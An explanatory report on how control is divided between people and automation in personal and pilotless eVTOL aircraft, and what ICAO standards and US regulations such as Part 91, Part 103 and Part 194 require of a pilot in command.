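# Human control and takeover in autonomous personal aircraft, and what regulation requires

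## Personal aircraft, control loops and the people in them

A personal aerial vehicle is a small aircraft for private trips by one or a few people, often with a non-professional at the controls. Most current designs are electric, and many are eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft). The case for them starts with how few people can fly. In *Transformational Autonomy and Personal Transportation*, a joint NASA and General Motors paper from the mid-2010s, Goodrich, Nickolaou and Moore counted just under 470,000 licensed pilots in the United States, against 210 million licensed drivers. Becoming proficient at flying on instruments, without outside visual references, cost roughly $30,000 and took at least 150 hours of training and practice. Automation that supplied most of that skill would open flying to many more people, but it would also raise the question of who deals with situations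 the automation cannot handle.

The simplest of these aircraft is the single-seater that its owner flies. Pivotal, a US manufacturer, sells the Helix from $190,000, according to the magazine FLYING. US rules class it as an ultralight, so the buyer needs no pilot certificate. The pilot flies it with a joystick, after about two weeks of training from Pivotal. The company designed the Helix for recreation, but its BlackFly, another single-seater, has also been used for emergency response. *Electric VTOL Aircraft Answer Real 911 Calls in North Carolina* (Daleo, 2026) describes a Hyde County paramedic who used one to answer an emergency call about 20 minutes faster than an ambulance.

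An air taxi carries paying passengers and, for now, a professional pilot. Joby Aviation's S4 has room for four passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification criteria for the S4 (Federal Register, 2024) describe an aircraft with a single pilot on board, flying under visual flight rules, which require weather clear enough to fly by eye. A taxi is not strictly a personal vehicle, and *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (Takacs and Haidegger, 2022) lists the two as separate uses, but the aircraft and their automation are closely related.

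Some aircraft, such as China's EHang EH216-S, carry passengers but no pilot. Wisk, a US company that began as a Boeing joint venture, is developing another, the Generation 6. Boeing's *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations (ConOps)* sets the end of this decade as the target for starting such flights in US airspace.

### Three nested loops

Flying consists of control loops. In each loop, a person or a computer repeatedly senses the aircraft's state, compares it with the desired state, and acts to reduce the difference. Goodrich and colleagues divide this work into three nested loops, and their division fits any vehicle, whether a person or a computer controls it.

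The innermost loop, the motion loop, keeps the aircraft steady and on its commanded path. When a gust lifts one wing and the aircraft rolls, the control surfaces or rotors move to roll it back. The loop runs almost continuously because these corrections must be fast, and losing it means losing control of the aircraft.

The manoeuvre loop encloses the motion loop. In it, the pilot or the software builds a picture of the immediate surroundings and plans the next stretch of flight, such as lining up with the runway, going around a cloud or keeping clear of another aeroplane. This produces a short trajectory for the motion loop to follow.

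The mission loop, the outermost, covers the choice of destination and route, the fuel reserve, the alternative landing sites, and the decision to continue, turn back or divert. Goodrich and colleagues also put loading, pre-flight inspection and talking to air traffic control here, because those tasks either come before departure or can tolerate some delay. That tolerance matters for human control because a supervisor on a radio link, or a passenger looking up from a book, might be in time to choose another landing site but will not be in time to correct a roll.

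In a conventional light aircraft without an autopilot, the pilot closes all three loops. The motion loop alone is hard work because the controls affect one another. A quick turn to a new heading, for example, takes coordinated elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle. Goodrich and colleagues estimated that the control task is 2 to 2.5 times as complex as a car's. An autopilot can steer along a programmed route for long periods, but it cannot detect whether the route is free of hazards or whether its own settings suit the conditions, so the pilot has to keep monitoring both.

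A fly-by-wire eVTOL permanently removes the pilot from the motion loop. The NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) reports that every eVTOL design now on offer uses indirect flight control, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the rotors. Joby's S4, for example, has no pedals and two hand controls, the left for speed and the right for direction, according to Aerospace America. AOPA, the US pilots' association, reports that in hover mode the aircraft stops where it is if the pilot lets go of the right control. Denham, a pilot who has flown the S4, told Aerospace America that the pilot commands glide slope, speed and direction while the software works out the propeller tilt, thrust and attitude. Joby calls this unified control. One of its test pilots told eVTOL News that the company modelled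 it closely on the F-35B, a fighter that can land vertically.

Designers disagree about how much to simplify the controls. Neogi and colleagues compare three schemes. In two of them, a sideways input commands sideways velocity in the hover, then bank angle and then roll rate as the aircraft accelerates into forward flight. In the third, EZ Fly, the same input commands a rate of turn at every speed. The pilot does not set the individual rotors in any of the three.

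In a pilotless aircraft, the software closes the motion and manoeuvre loops and shares the mission loop with people on the ground, while the passengers close none of the loops. Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) provides for a fleet manager, who defines the mission before the flight and then monitors and reroutes it, and a "multi-vehicle supervisor", who can adjust the mission of an aircraft in the air.

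| Aircraft | Motion loop (keep it steady) | Manoeuvre loop (fly a safe path) | Mission loop (where to go, when to divert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional light aircraft, flown by hand | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Fly-by-wire eVTOL with a pilot | Computers | Pilot, through the computers | Pilot |
| Pilotless passenger aircraft | Computers | Computers | Ground staff and software |

### In, on and out of the loop

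A person is *in* the loop when the flight cannot continue unless they act, *on* the loop when they watch and may intervene, and *out* of the loop when they cannot intervene. These terms are precise only when we specify which loop we mean. The pilot of an S4 is in the manoeuvre loop but out of the motion loop. A light-aircraft pilot with the autopilot engaged is on the motion loop, since they can take back the controls by pressing one button. A claim that an aircraft "keeps a human in the loop" could therefore mean that a person flies it, or only that a person can tell it to land somewhere else.

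Other terms describe the whole aircraft, and regulators' usage of them differs in a way that causes confusion. ICAO (the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation) defines a remotely piloted aircraft as an unmanned aircraft with a pilot at a remote station. The command link is the data link between the aircraft and that station. "Unmanned" means only that no pilot is on board, so an air taxi carrying four passengers and no pilot is an unmanned aircraft.

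"Automatic" and "autonomous" are harder to tell apart. According to *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), an automatic drone flies a route that its operator set beforehand, and a remote pilot has to step in when something happens that it wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone handles unforeseen emergencies by itself. ICAO's Circular 328, from 2011, instead defined an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *autonomous aircraft*.

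An aircraft that can handle every emergency alone, but whose supervisor on the ground can still order it to divert, is autonomous under EASA's description but not under ICAO's, because a pilot can intervene. Manufacturers tend to talk about what their aircraft can do unaided, while the strict legal sense depends on whether anyone is able to intervene.

### Levels of automation and the trouble in the middle

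Engineers often grade automation on a scale. The best-known scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), runs from Level 0, a car with no driving automation, to Level 5, a car that never needs a driver. Takacs and Haidegger adapted it, by way of a similar scale for drones, to aircraft that take off vertically.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | At most, steadies the aircraft | Controls heading, speed and altitude |
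| 1: pilot assistance | Helps with critical manoeuvres and cruising | Flies, and can adjust heading, speed and altitude |
| 2: partial | Takes off, cruises along preset points, avoids collisions, lands | Supervises at all times |
| 3: conditional | Also changes its trajectory in flight | Does not supervise, but must take over if the aircraft leaves its operational domain |
| 4: high | Handles everything within its domain, emergencies included; lands or hovers if forced out of it | Needs no licence and does not supervise |
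| 5: full | Flies everything | Has no controls to use |

The operational domain is the set of conditions, such as places and weather, for which the designers built the automation.

The middle levels of automation are the difficult ones, because at the lowest level the pilot is flying and so already knows what the aircraft is doing, and at the highest nobody has to know. At Level 2 a person watches for long stretches without acting. Goodrich and colleagues, writing about cars at the same level, concluded that safety then depends to a very high degree on the driver's vigilance, judgment and manual skill. They likened Level 2 to the autopilots that aeroplanes have carried for decades.

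At Level 3, the pilot does not have to monitor the flight and may read or look out of the window, but must take control when the aircraft reaches the limits of its automation. The takeover problem is that the pilot must then work out where the aircraft is, what it is doing and what has gone wrong, and fly it in conditions the software could not handle. The pilot may also have had very little recent practice, because the automation has done all the ordinary flying.

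Takacs and Haidegger propose that the aircraft issue its handover request early enough for the pilot to regain a minimum of situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening and what comes next. This is sensible for trouble that the automation can detect in advance, such as bad weather, but does little for a motor or sensor that fails without notice. They also give no figure for how early the request must come.

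Sources disagree about what the human should be doing at Level 3. Takacs and Haidegger started from a drone scale in which the Level 3 operator must be ready to take over immediately, but in their own version the pilot does not supervise. They describe the Level 3 driver on the SAE scale as "actively supervising", while Goodrich and colleagues say the same SAE level allows the driver to be immersed in something else. A person who must act at once needs a quite different aircraft from a person who has stopped paying attention, so the label "Level 3" leaves the most important design question open.

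Neogi and colleagues call the general form of this problem an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to do a task and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other in addition to its existing tasks. Their example is an automatic hover mode. Depending on how the mode engages and slows the aircraft, the pilot may need to check the displays often to know what it is doing. At Level 3 the mismatch remains, but the human no longer does the monitoring that would have compensated for it.

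The reason to keep a human in reserve is that people handle surprises that no designer planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. Automation would have to replace what pilots did in these incidents. The sample includes only successful interventions, so it cannot show how often pilots fail or make matters worse. Researchers have little data on how people handle such surprises, and Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOLs to keep relying on humans to do so for the foreseeable future.

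### Why the car is a poor guide

Much of this vocabulary, and some of the optimism, comes from cars. Goodrich and colleagues noted that a car can typically get from cruising speed to a reasonably safe stop at the roadside in well under a minute. They also cited research suggesting that a driver needs about five seconds' notice to take over on a highway. If the driver of a Level 3 car responds too late or ignores the request, the car can, at worst, slow down and stop.

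After a failure, an aircraft cannot pull over as a car can. It must keep flying until it reaches somewhere it can land, and all three control loops must still be closed during that flight. An eVTOL can stop in mid-air, and Takacs and Haidegger count hovering as a safe state, but only a brief hover is possible because it drains the battery faster than flying on wings does. The aircraft still has to land somewhere.

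The same fact makes the mission loop far more demanding than in a car. A driver can set off with a phone app and pull over in heavy rain. Before a cross-country flight, US rules require the pilot to know the forecast, the fuel needed, the runway lengths and the alternatives if the destination becomes unusable. Goodrich and colleagues pointed out that much of this calls for judgment about risk, which is harder to automate than route-finding. The aircraft's physical condition also matters more, since a thin layer of frost on the wings makes an aeroplane unfit to fly, while a car still drives well under a layer of ice.

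Aircraft also have to account for hazards much farther away than cars do. The driverless prototypes of the time sensed the road mostly within about 200 yards. Pilots keep at least 20 miles from active thunderstorms, and the radar picture they receive by data link can be more than 15 minutes old. Planning a manoeuvre, however, is generally easier in the air, where traffic is sparse and an airway extends four miles to either side of its centreline.

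Goodrich and colleagues concluded that driverless-car technology was necessary for self-piloting aircraft but not sufficient. They thought a division of labour was more likely, with automation handling the motion loop full time and a more lightly trained person managing the mission and its risks. One reason was that most of the events behind US personal-flying accidents in 2012 were breakdowns in the motion and manoeuvre loops, where automation is strongest. Their paper dealt mainly with fixed-wing aeroplanes and is about a decade old, and automation has since flown much longer trips. In 2026 Joby sent an automated Cessna Caravan across the United States with a safety pilot on board and an operator monitoring it from the ground. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that, according to Joby, the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing.

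The commercial market is less advanced than the demonstrations. By 1 December 2026 no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate, the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and nobody had bought an air-taxi ticket that year, according to AIN, an aviation news outlet. The Helix is on sale without a certificate because US rules exempt ultralights. Joby applied for its certificate in 2018. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reported in November that Joby and its rival Archer now expected their first commercial passenger flights in the United States in 2027. Joby was waiting for FAA test pilots to begin certification flights, and Archer had yet to fly its Midnight aircraft from hover to wing-borne flight with a pilot on board.

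## Why aviation law puts a human in command

ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, a paper for a regional meeting, notes that civil aviation has so far relied on a pilot who directs the aircraft from inside it. The law gives that person, the pilot in command, responsibility for the flight and final authority over it. In ASTM International's *Making Autonomous Flight a Reality*, Anna Dietrich, who helped lead the standards body's review of US flight rules, says all existing regulations assume a directly responsible person on board, even where the autopilot does much of the flying.

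Flight rules seldom give reasons for the duties they list, but the duties suggest why the law puts a person in command. A person can handle failures that designers did not foresee, see and avoid other aircraft, talk to air traffic controllers, decide to break a rule in an emergency, and be held responsible for what happened. Most of these reasons do not require the person to be on board, and some do not require a person at all.

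The newest evidence on how far a pilot's duties can be reassigned is Annex 6 Part IV, a set of international standards for remotely piloted aircraft that began to apply on 26 November 2026. Drafting them required deciding which duties a person on the ground, or a machine, could take over.

### Failures that nobody planned for

Automation is dependable only in situations its designers provided for, and they cannot list in advance everything that will go wrong. A person can improvise, so keeping one in reserve should save some flights that the automation would lose. The incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite support this conclusion, since pilots often dealt with malfunctions that had no checklist.

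A person who can take control of an aircraft can cause accidents as well as prevent them. Margaret Nagle, head of policy at the drone-delivery company Wing, told an industry panel that robust automation makes flying safer by leaving less room for human error, according to DroneDJ's *XPONENTIAL*. Wing has a commercial interest in this view, but the logic holds. Human intervention improves safety only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. That balance may shift as automation improves, because the human will have fewer failures to catch, while mistaken interventions may not become rarer.

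The argument also depends on which control loop has failed. In a fly-by-wire eVTOL, only the computers can coordinate the rotors, so if all the computers fail, the pilot cannot take over. A human backup is more useful in the manoeuvre and mission loops, for example in choosing a field to land in. Even there, some automation can land at the nearest suitable site without diagnosing the fault, as long as the aircraft can still fly that far.

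### Seeing and avoiding other aircraft

Controllers do not direct every aircraft, and not every aircraft transmits its position, so someone has to keep a lookout. For most of aviation's history, the only way to do that was with a pilot's eyes, but this is no longer true. The law's purpose is for aircraft to detect and avoid other traffic, and a sensor that did this as well as a pilot would also serve that purpose.

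Part IV accepts this. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), which reproduces Part IV as a national standard, replaces "see and avoid" with "detect and avoid". A remotely piloted aircraft must carry an automated system that performs collision-avoidance manoeuvres, unless the remote pilot can adequately avoid collisions by other means. A state may also approve flights without such a system if the operator shows that they are equally safe. Some of the detection equipment can be on the ground.

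A better reason to keep a human here is that avoiding one hazard can create another. An aircraft that descends to avoid traffic may hit a hill. Part IV counts terrain, weather and wake turbulence as hazards too, but the international equipment standards will at first cover only airborne traffic. The remote pilot must therefore be able to recognise when an automated manoeuvre needs overriding and to override it, except when the command link is interrupted. The drafters accepted that during an interruption the aircraft avoids traffic automatically and no human can correct it.

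### Talking to controllers and breaking rules

Controllers manage traffic largely by voice, so someone has to understand their instructions, confirm them and sometimes explain why the aircraft cannot comply. A person on the ground can do this. Part IV requires remote crews to show that they can speak and understand the language used on the radio, and requires remote pilot stations to have a way to contact controllers.

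A machine might handle communication as well. Dave Stevens of Joby Aviation, a lead writer of the ASTM review, pointed out that "radio communication" in the US rules implies live speech. If the rules said only "communication", aircraft could use a digital link, which can carry far more information than a voice. This would help only where controllers and the other pilots who now listen on the same frequency could receive the messages.

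The pilot's power to break rules is harder to hand over to an automated system. Rule-makers cannot foresee every emergency, so the law lets the pilot in command deviate from flight rules when safety requires it, and authorities examine the decision afterwards. Under Part IV, a remote pilot who breaks a local rule in an emergency must notify the authorities without delay. If the state requires a written report, the pilot normally has ten days to submit it.

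Engineers could program an aircraft to cross closed airspace when its battery falls below a set level, but a regulator who approved that program would in effect be adding an exception to the rule. The pilot's power also covers cases that nobody wrote down, so this argument again depends on unforeseen failures. It is an argument for having someone with judgment who knows enough about the emergency and can intervene, whether aboard or elsewhere.

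### Someone must be answerable

After an accident, people want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that whoever was at fault will face consequences. A machine cannot pay damages or suffer a penalty, but a company can pay damages and lose its permission to fly. The argument that a human must be in command because a machine cannot be held accountable therefore does not hold.

In *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, Stovold and Wilson (2026) explain that the convention, which governs compensation claims from international flights, already makes the carrier liable whatever technology it uses. They expect many of its core provisions to work unchanged for autonomous aircraft, but find it difficult to divide responsibility among the carrier, the manufacturer, the software developer and the supplier of an AI system.

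Governments have started to raise the issue of liability for autonomous aircraft but have not settled it. Kazakhstan asked ICAO's 2025 Assembly to set up a study group on a new liability instrument for autonomous aviation, but ICAO did not add the proposal to its legal programme. In its May 2026 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales also said that international work on liability may be needed.

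A company can compensate people for an automated system's decision more easily than it can explain the decision. Stephen Cook, who chairs the ASTM committee behind the review, noted that investigators can ask a pilot "Why did you do that?" and wondered whether they could do the same with an automated system. Flight data can show what the software sensed and did, sometimes more accurately than a pilot remembers, but it does not necessarily show why the system selected one action over another or whether the choice was reasonable.

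Meeting this demand by naming a human who has little real control would give the public someone to blame without making the flight any safer. That person would be answerable for decisions the software made, which is the authority–responsibility mismatch that Neogi and colleagues describe.

### Where the person has to be

| What the law wants | Person on board? | Could a machine do it? | Could a company do it? |
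|---|---|---|---|
| Handle unforeseen failures | Helpful, but someone able to intervene remotely may be enough | Partly, through a general fallback such as landing | Only through staff able to intervene |
| Avoid other aircraft | Not needed | Yes, for airborne traffic | Only by supplying the equipment or staff |
| Talk to controllers | Not needed | Yes, if the rules and the other parties accept digital messages | Through its staff |
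| Break a rule in an emergency | Not needed if a remote person knows enough | Only where a regulator has approved the exception in advance | Only through staff able to intervene |
| Explain what happened | Not needed | Partly, through its records | Yes, given good records |
| Compensate victims | Not needed | No | Yes |

The case for a person on board is strongest for unforeseen failures. According to a note in Part IV, remote pilots may have only a limited view of the ground near the aircraft in an emergency, and may have to rely much more on scenarios planned beforehand. Those scenarios don't cover a failure nobody foresaw, and if the failure also cuts the command link, the remote pilot can do nothing. But a person on board, including a passenger, helps only if they know what to do and have the controls to do it.

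### Rewriting the rules function by function

For a technical report published in March 2022, ASTM's advisory committee AC377 went through 3,171 lines of Part 91, the general US operating and flight rules, to check whether a fully autonomous aircraft could comply with them as written. The committee left out some kinds of aircraft, including small drones and ultralights such as the Helix.

According to ASTM International, 85% of the language presented no barrier. Another 1% would slow the process because its wording was acceptable but its assumptions might cause difficulties in practice. A further 10% needed a small adjustment. Some of these rules use words such as "person" or "crewmember", which exclude a machine. Others require equipment to be aboard the aircraft, when a remote pilot needs only access to the information. The last 4% presented large barriers, mostly because of the definition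 of "pilot in command".

These percentages measure the amount of text, and a few lines about final authority matter more than pages of minor requirements. The committee was also testing whether the rules would allow an autonomous aircraft, not whether a machine could do the pilot's work safely.

The committee's remedy is to break the rules down by function. For each rule, its members identified the human pilot's job and asked whether a remote operator supervising from the ground could do it under the existing wording, whether onboard automation could, or whether neither could. Dietrich hopes the people who write technical standards will do the same, so that a single aircraft's certification can treat some functions as more autonomous than others.

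Section 91.3 is a good test of the method. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. It allows the pilot to deviate from the rules of Part 91 as far as an emergency requires, and it obliges a pilot who has done so to send the FAA a written report on request. Taken apart, it contains several jobs that could go to different holders:

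- **Final authority.** A remote supervisor could exercise it while the command link works. Automation could make many of the same decisions, but the current definition of pilot in command admits only a person.
- **Deviating in an emergency.** Automation could follow exceptions approved in advance. The open-ended power needs a person who can intervene.
- **Reporting afterwards.** The company operating the aircraft could write the report from recorded flight data.
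- **Direct responsibility.** This has to stay with a person or move to a company, because software cannot bear the consequences.

Stevens proposed a quicker fix. If the law defined the pilot in command as "a person or an appropriately certified automated system", the rules that use the term would not have to change. This would remove the barrier in the text but also give the automated system every job in section 91.3 at once, including responsibility. That fits poorly with the committee's own method, which has the advantage of letting different holders take different jobs. Cook said the committee had considered the pilot's authority, liability and accountability before suggesting any change to the definition, and listed them among the challenges it had identified.

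### Judging outcomes instead of autonomy

A regulator could also ask only how safe a flight is, regardless of who or what is flying. Jay Merkle, who headed the FAA's office for integrating drones, took this view on the same panel as Nagle, saying that the regulatory side has no concept of autonomy "because we regulate safety outcomes". In practice, according to DroneDJ, the FAA judges an application on the safety of the whole operation and does not approve it just for featuring a particular piece of autonomous software.

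Traditional aviation assumes a pilot in the loop, whereas many drones have a human on the loop, who dispatches the aircraft and monitors it. Merkle said the whole community was finding it hard to describe how well that arrangement performs. He expected the human's role to shift from piloting towards acting as a company agent who dispatches and oversees flights.

If regulators judge only outcomes, most of the case for a human pilot depends on evidence. A machine that avoids traffic and handles failures as safely as a pilot should be acceptable. But answerability is not a safety outcome. An aircraft could have an excellent safety record and still leave a victim's family with nobody to question or sue.

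The approach also depends on data. Merkle was talking about drones, which can build up many flights with nobody on board. A new passenger aircraft starts with very few flights, and its designers cannot learn from accidents as drone designers can, because people would be on board. Requiring a pilot lets a regulator draw on the long record of piloted flying, although that record comes from aircraft with quite different controls.

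### Article 8 and the line between remote and autonomous

Under Article 8 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, nobody may fly an aircraft without a pilot over a member state's territory unless that state has given special authorisation. The flight must follow the terms of that authorisation. Each state also undertakes to control pilotless flights, wherever civil aircraft may fly, so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft". A 1929 protocol to the earlier Paris Convention already contained a similar requirement for special authorisation.

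Article 8 allows pilotless flight but requires the consent of each country where the aircraft flies. It addresses the danger to other aircraft but not to people inside the pilotless aircraft, whom its drafters probably did not have in mind.

"Without a pilot" here means without a pilot on board. The foreword to Part IV, as reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, applies Article 8 to all unmanned aircraft, whether remotely piloted, fully automated or a combination, so a skilled supervisor on the ground does not exempt an aircraft. At a workshop in Nairobi, ICAO (2025) explained that the operator needs authorisation from the state where the aircraft takes off and special authorisation from each other state it will fly over, and normally has to apply at least seven days before the flight.

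ICAO also divides unmanned aircraft by whether a pilot can intervene. The glossary of its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* keeps Circular 328's definition of an "autonomous aircraft" as one in which no pilot can intervene, but separately defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without the pilot intervening. An aircraft could therefore fly an entire route by itself and still count as remotely piloted, provided that a pilot could have intervened.

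According to the manual, neither term has official status within ICAO, so both are working definitions and not binding law. ASTM's committee defines an autonomous system more loosely, as one that does not require human decisions, which is closer to EASA's definition.

### What Annex 6 Part IV says

ICAO announced in April 2024 that it had adopted Part IV. Part IV completed a set of three requirements for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft: a licence for the remote pilot, an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft and a certificate for the operator. The new standards apply to member states from 26 November 2026.

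Part IV covers only international flights by certificated aircraft systems whose operators are authorised to fly internationally, according to the description of ICAO's *Annex 6* (2024). ICAO encourages but does not require states to apply the same standards to domestic flights. Ranito's *Dangerous Goods Provisions to Support Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists other exclusions, including fully autonomous aircraft, flights at very low altitude and the carriage of people.

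Under the text reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, a human can intervene in most circumstances. The remote pilot station must let the pilot control the aircraft and deal with emergencies. A remote pilot in command may control only one aircraft at a time, which would rule out a supervisor who commands several at once. When control passes from one station to another, the first pilot remains responsible until the second confirms that they have control.

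The exception is a lost command link. The aircraft must then be able to follow a pre-programmed, predictable flight profile, and the operator must make sure before take-off that it will follow the published procedures. Nobody on the ground can manage that part of the flight. Yet the remote pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft's operation and safety from the moment it is ready to move until it has stopped and its engines are off, and Part IV makes no exception for a lost link. The pilot can therefore remain responsible after losing the power to intervene. This is reasonable if the pilot is answering for preparation and for decisions made before the link failed, but much less so if the pilot has to answer for what the software did afterwards.

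A note to the chapter on applicability says that the standards "do not currently support operations of RPA [remotely piloted aircraft] carrying persons on board". Under ICAO's drafting conventions, a note is not part of a standard, so this one marks a gap in the standards and does not ban such flights. The gap is wide, since the chapter on cabin crew and several sections on passenger equipment are empty and reserved for future use, and there are no search and rescue provisions for these aircraft.

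Filling the gap will take more than adding requirements for seats and safety equipment. Under Part IV, remote pilots choosing an emergency landing site are to put the safety of people on the ground ahead of recovering the aircraft. That choice is easy when nobody is on board, because it is between lives and property. If the aircraft carries four passengers, the pilot has to weigh their safety against that of people on the ground, and the present rule was not written for that decision.

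Pilotless passenger services can start before ICAO resolves this, because Part IV does not govern flights that stay within one country. Stovold and Wilson note that China granted its first operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft in 2025, for uses that include sightseeing and tourism.

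## What United States rules require today

Under ICAO's standards, each country regulates its own domestic flights, so a trip that starts and ends in the United States comes under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). No part of Title 14 deals specifically with personal aircraft that fly themselves, so a would-be owner has to check whether any rule written for another purpose applies.

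Suppose someone who has never learned to fly wants to ride alone in a two-seat electric aircraft. It takes off vertically, cruises on wings and flies the whole trip by itself. The rider chooses the destination, pays no fare, and can press a button to order an early landing, but has no other controls.

### Three sections that assume a pilot

The first rules that apply to the owner are in Part 91, the general operating rules that ASTM's committee reviewed. Section 91.3 puts the pilot in command in charge of the flight. The definitions in section 1.1 reserve that title for a person with the right ratings for the aircraft, so the rider cannot hold it. Under section 91.7, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the pilot in command also decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly and must discontinue the flight if a mechanical, electrical or structural fault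 makes it unairworthy.

Section 91.113, in the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires "each person operating an aircraft" to keep watch so as to see and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather permits, even on an instrument flight. Section 1.1 defines "operate" broadly enough to include authorising an aircraft's use, and "person" includes a company. The rider who dispatches the two-seater therefore probably has this duty, and a company supervising the flight might have it too. Cameras and software could help them, but on its face the section still requires a person to keep watch.

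The licensing rule, Section 61.3, bars anyone from serving as a "required pilot flight crewmember" without a pilot certificate, as quoted in *Requirement for Certificates, Ratings, Privileges, and Authorizations*, a guide from the flight-training site Angle of Attack. Most pilots also need a medical certificate, although those flying under the more limited sport pilot certificate can generally use a driver's licence instead.

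Section 61.3 applies only to required pilots. An aircraft's approval sets the minimum crew it may fly with, and section 91.9 obliges anyone operating it to follow the limits in its flight manual. If the two-seater's manual calls for one pilot, a rider travelling alone would be serving as that pilot and breaking section 61.3. If the FAA approved the aircraft with a minimum crew of zero, section 61.3 would not apply to the rider.

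But with a minimum crew of zero, nobody would perform the pilot's other duties. Section 91.17, for example, bars crew members from flying within eight hours of drinking alcohol, and bars pilots from carrying anyone who appears intoxicated, except in an emergency. Neither rule would keep a drunk passenger off an aircraft with no pilot, because the first applies only to crew members and the second only to pilots.

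The FAA may waive any rule listed in section 91.905 if the flight can still be safe, according to its final rule *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024). For rules not on the list, an operator can petition for an exemption. The right-of-way rule is on the list, so an operator could ask for a waiver to use sensors instead of a pilot's eyes to watch for other aircraft. Section 91.3 is not, so an operator would need an exemption to fly with no pilot in command.

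### Ultralights: no certificate, and no second seat

Ultralights avoid the licensing problem. Under the eCFR's *Part 103—Ultralight Vehicles*, the operator does not need a pilot or medical certificate or have to meet any age or experience requirement, and the vehicle does not need an airworthiness certificate or registration. Part 91 does not apply to ultralights, so they have no pilot in command in the sense of section 91.3.

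In exchange, Part 103 sets tight limits:

| Limit | What Part 103 allows |
|---|---|
| People | One occupant |
| Purpose | Recreation or sport only |
| Empty weight, if powered | Under 254 pounds, not counting floats and emergency safety devices |
| Fuel | 5 US gallons |
| Top speed in level flight | 55 knots (about 63 mph) |
| Stall speed with power off | 24 knots |
| Time | Daylight, or twilight with an anticollision light in uncontrolled airspace |
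| Place | Not over congested areas or open-air crowds; near most busy airports only with controllers' permission |

Part 103 limits fuel but not battery capacity. Batteries still count toward the weight limit, so an electric ultralight can carry little extra battery for more range. Part 103 also restricts where ultralights may fly, which rules out much of what people want a personal aircraft for, such as flying into a city. It allows flights only for recreation or sport, so a flight to an emergency, like the paramedic's in Hyde County, needs a waiver or some authority other than Part 103.

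The person on board must still, by law, see and avoid other aircraft, give way to all of them, and create no hazard to other people or property. According to the FAA's original explanation, which the ultralight association USUA reproduces, the rule is meant to reduce conflict with other airspace users and protect people and property on the ground. The rule largely leaves the occupant to judge their own risk.

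Part 103 does not limit automation. On the text alone, a non-pilot could let a single-seater fly itself, provided they kept a lookout and could steer away from traffic. A sleeping occupant could not meet the duty to see and avoid other aircraft. An occupant with only a landing button probably could not either, because descending may take the aircraft towards traffic. Part 103 therefore seems to allow a human on the loop in an ultralight, but not a human out of the loop.

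The two-seater does not qualify because the definition covers vehicles used, or intended for use, by a single occupant. A second seat is strong evidence of an intention to carry two people, even if it stays empty. The FAA explains that a vehicle outside the limits counts as an aircraft, so it needs an airworthiness certificate and registration, and its operator must meet the same certification requirements as other aircraft operators.

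### The ten-year rule for powered-lift

US law would class the two-seater as a powered-lift because it takes off vertically and cruises on wings. A wingless multicopter such as the EHang EH216-S would fall outside this category, which requires fixed wings to provide most of the lift in level flight.

In November 2024 the FAA issued a Special Federal Aviation Regulation for powered-lift aircraft, now Part 194 of Title 14. The FAA describes such a regulation as an interim rule for a unique situation, and plans to gather data from real flights while this one is in force. It expires on 21 January 2035, according to the eCFR's *Part 194—Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 120*. Several manufacturers and industry groups asked for a review every two or three years. The FAA agreed that reviews would be useful but declined to set a timetable because nobody knew when the data would be available.

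Part 194 supplements the ordinary rules, so sections 91.3, 91.113 and 61.3 still apply. It also requires every pilot in command of a powered-lift aircraft to hold a type rating, which is a qualification for one particular model. Pilots of most small aeroplanes need only a rating for a whole class, such as single-engine land aeroplanes. The FAA decided that powered-lift aircraft differ too much in their controls and handling to be grouped into classes, and that it had too little operating data to identify what they have in common.

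Part 194 shortens some training, but mostly for professionals. It cuts the time that candidates for a commercial certificate must spend as pilot in command of a powered-lift from 50 hours to 35, of which 15 can be in an advanced simulator. This is open only to people who already hold a commercial certificate and an instrument rating for aeroplanes or helicopters. The concession for private pilots is smaller. They can get a type rating without an instrument rating, but it is valid only for visual flight. They can keep that limited rating indefinitely unless the aircraft is large or jet-powered. Other pilots must remove the limitation within two calendar months or stop using the rating.

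The rule still requires the aircraft to have a pilot, but it allows for automation in pilot training and testing, so the pilot may need fewer skills. Some powered-lift cannot perform every manoeuvre in the standard flight test. Where the FAA has given permission, an examiner can waive such a manoeuvre, and candidates for a private certificate who are earning the type rating at the same time need not train for it. Student pilots can learn in an aircraft with a single set of controls if the instructor can reach the controls and intervene immediately, or they can train in a simulator before flying solo.

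Section 135.93, which covers commercial flights, bars aeroplanes from using an autopilot below certain heights. The limits keep the aircraft high enough to clear obstacles while the pilot notices a malfunction, disengages the autopilot and corrects the flight path. Helicopters are exempt, but the FAA proposed to apply the limits to powered-lift aircraft.

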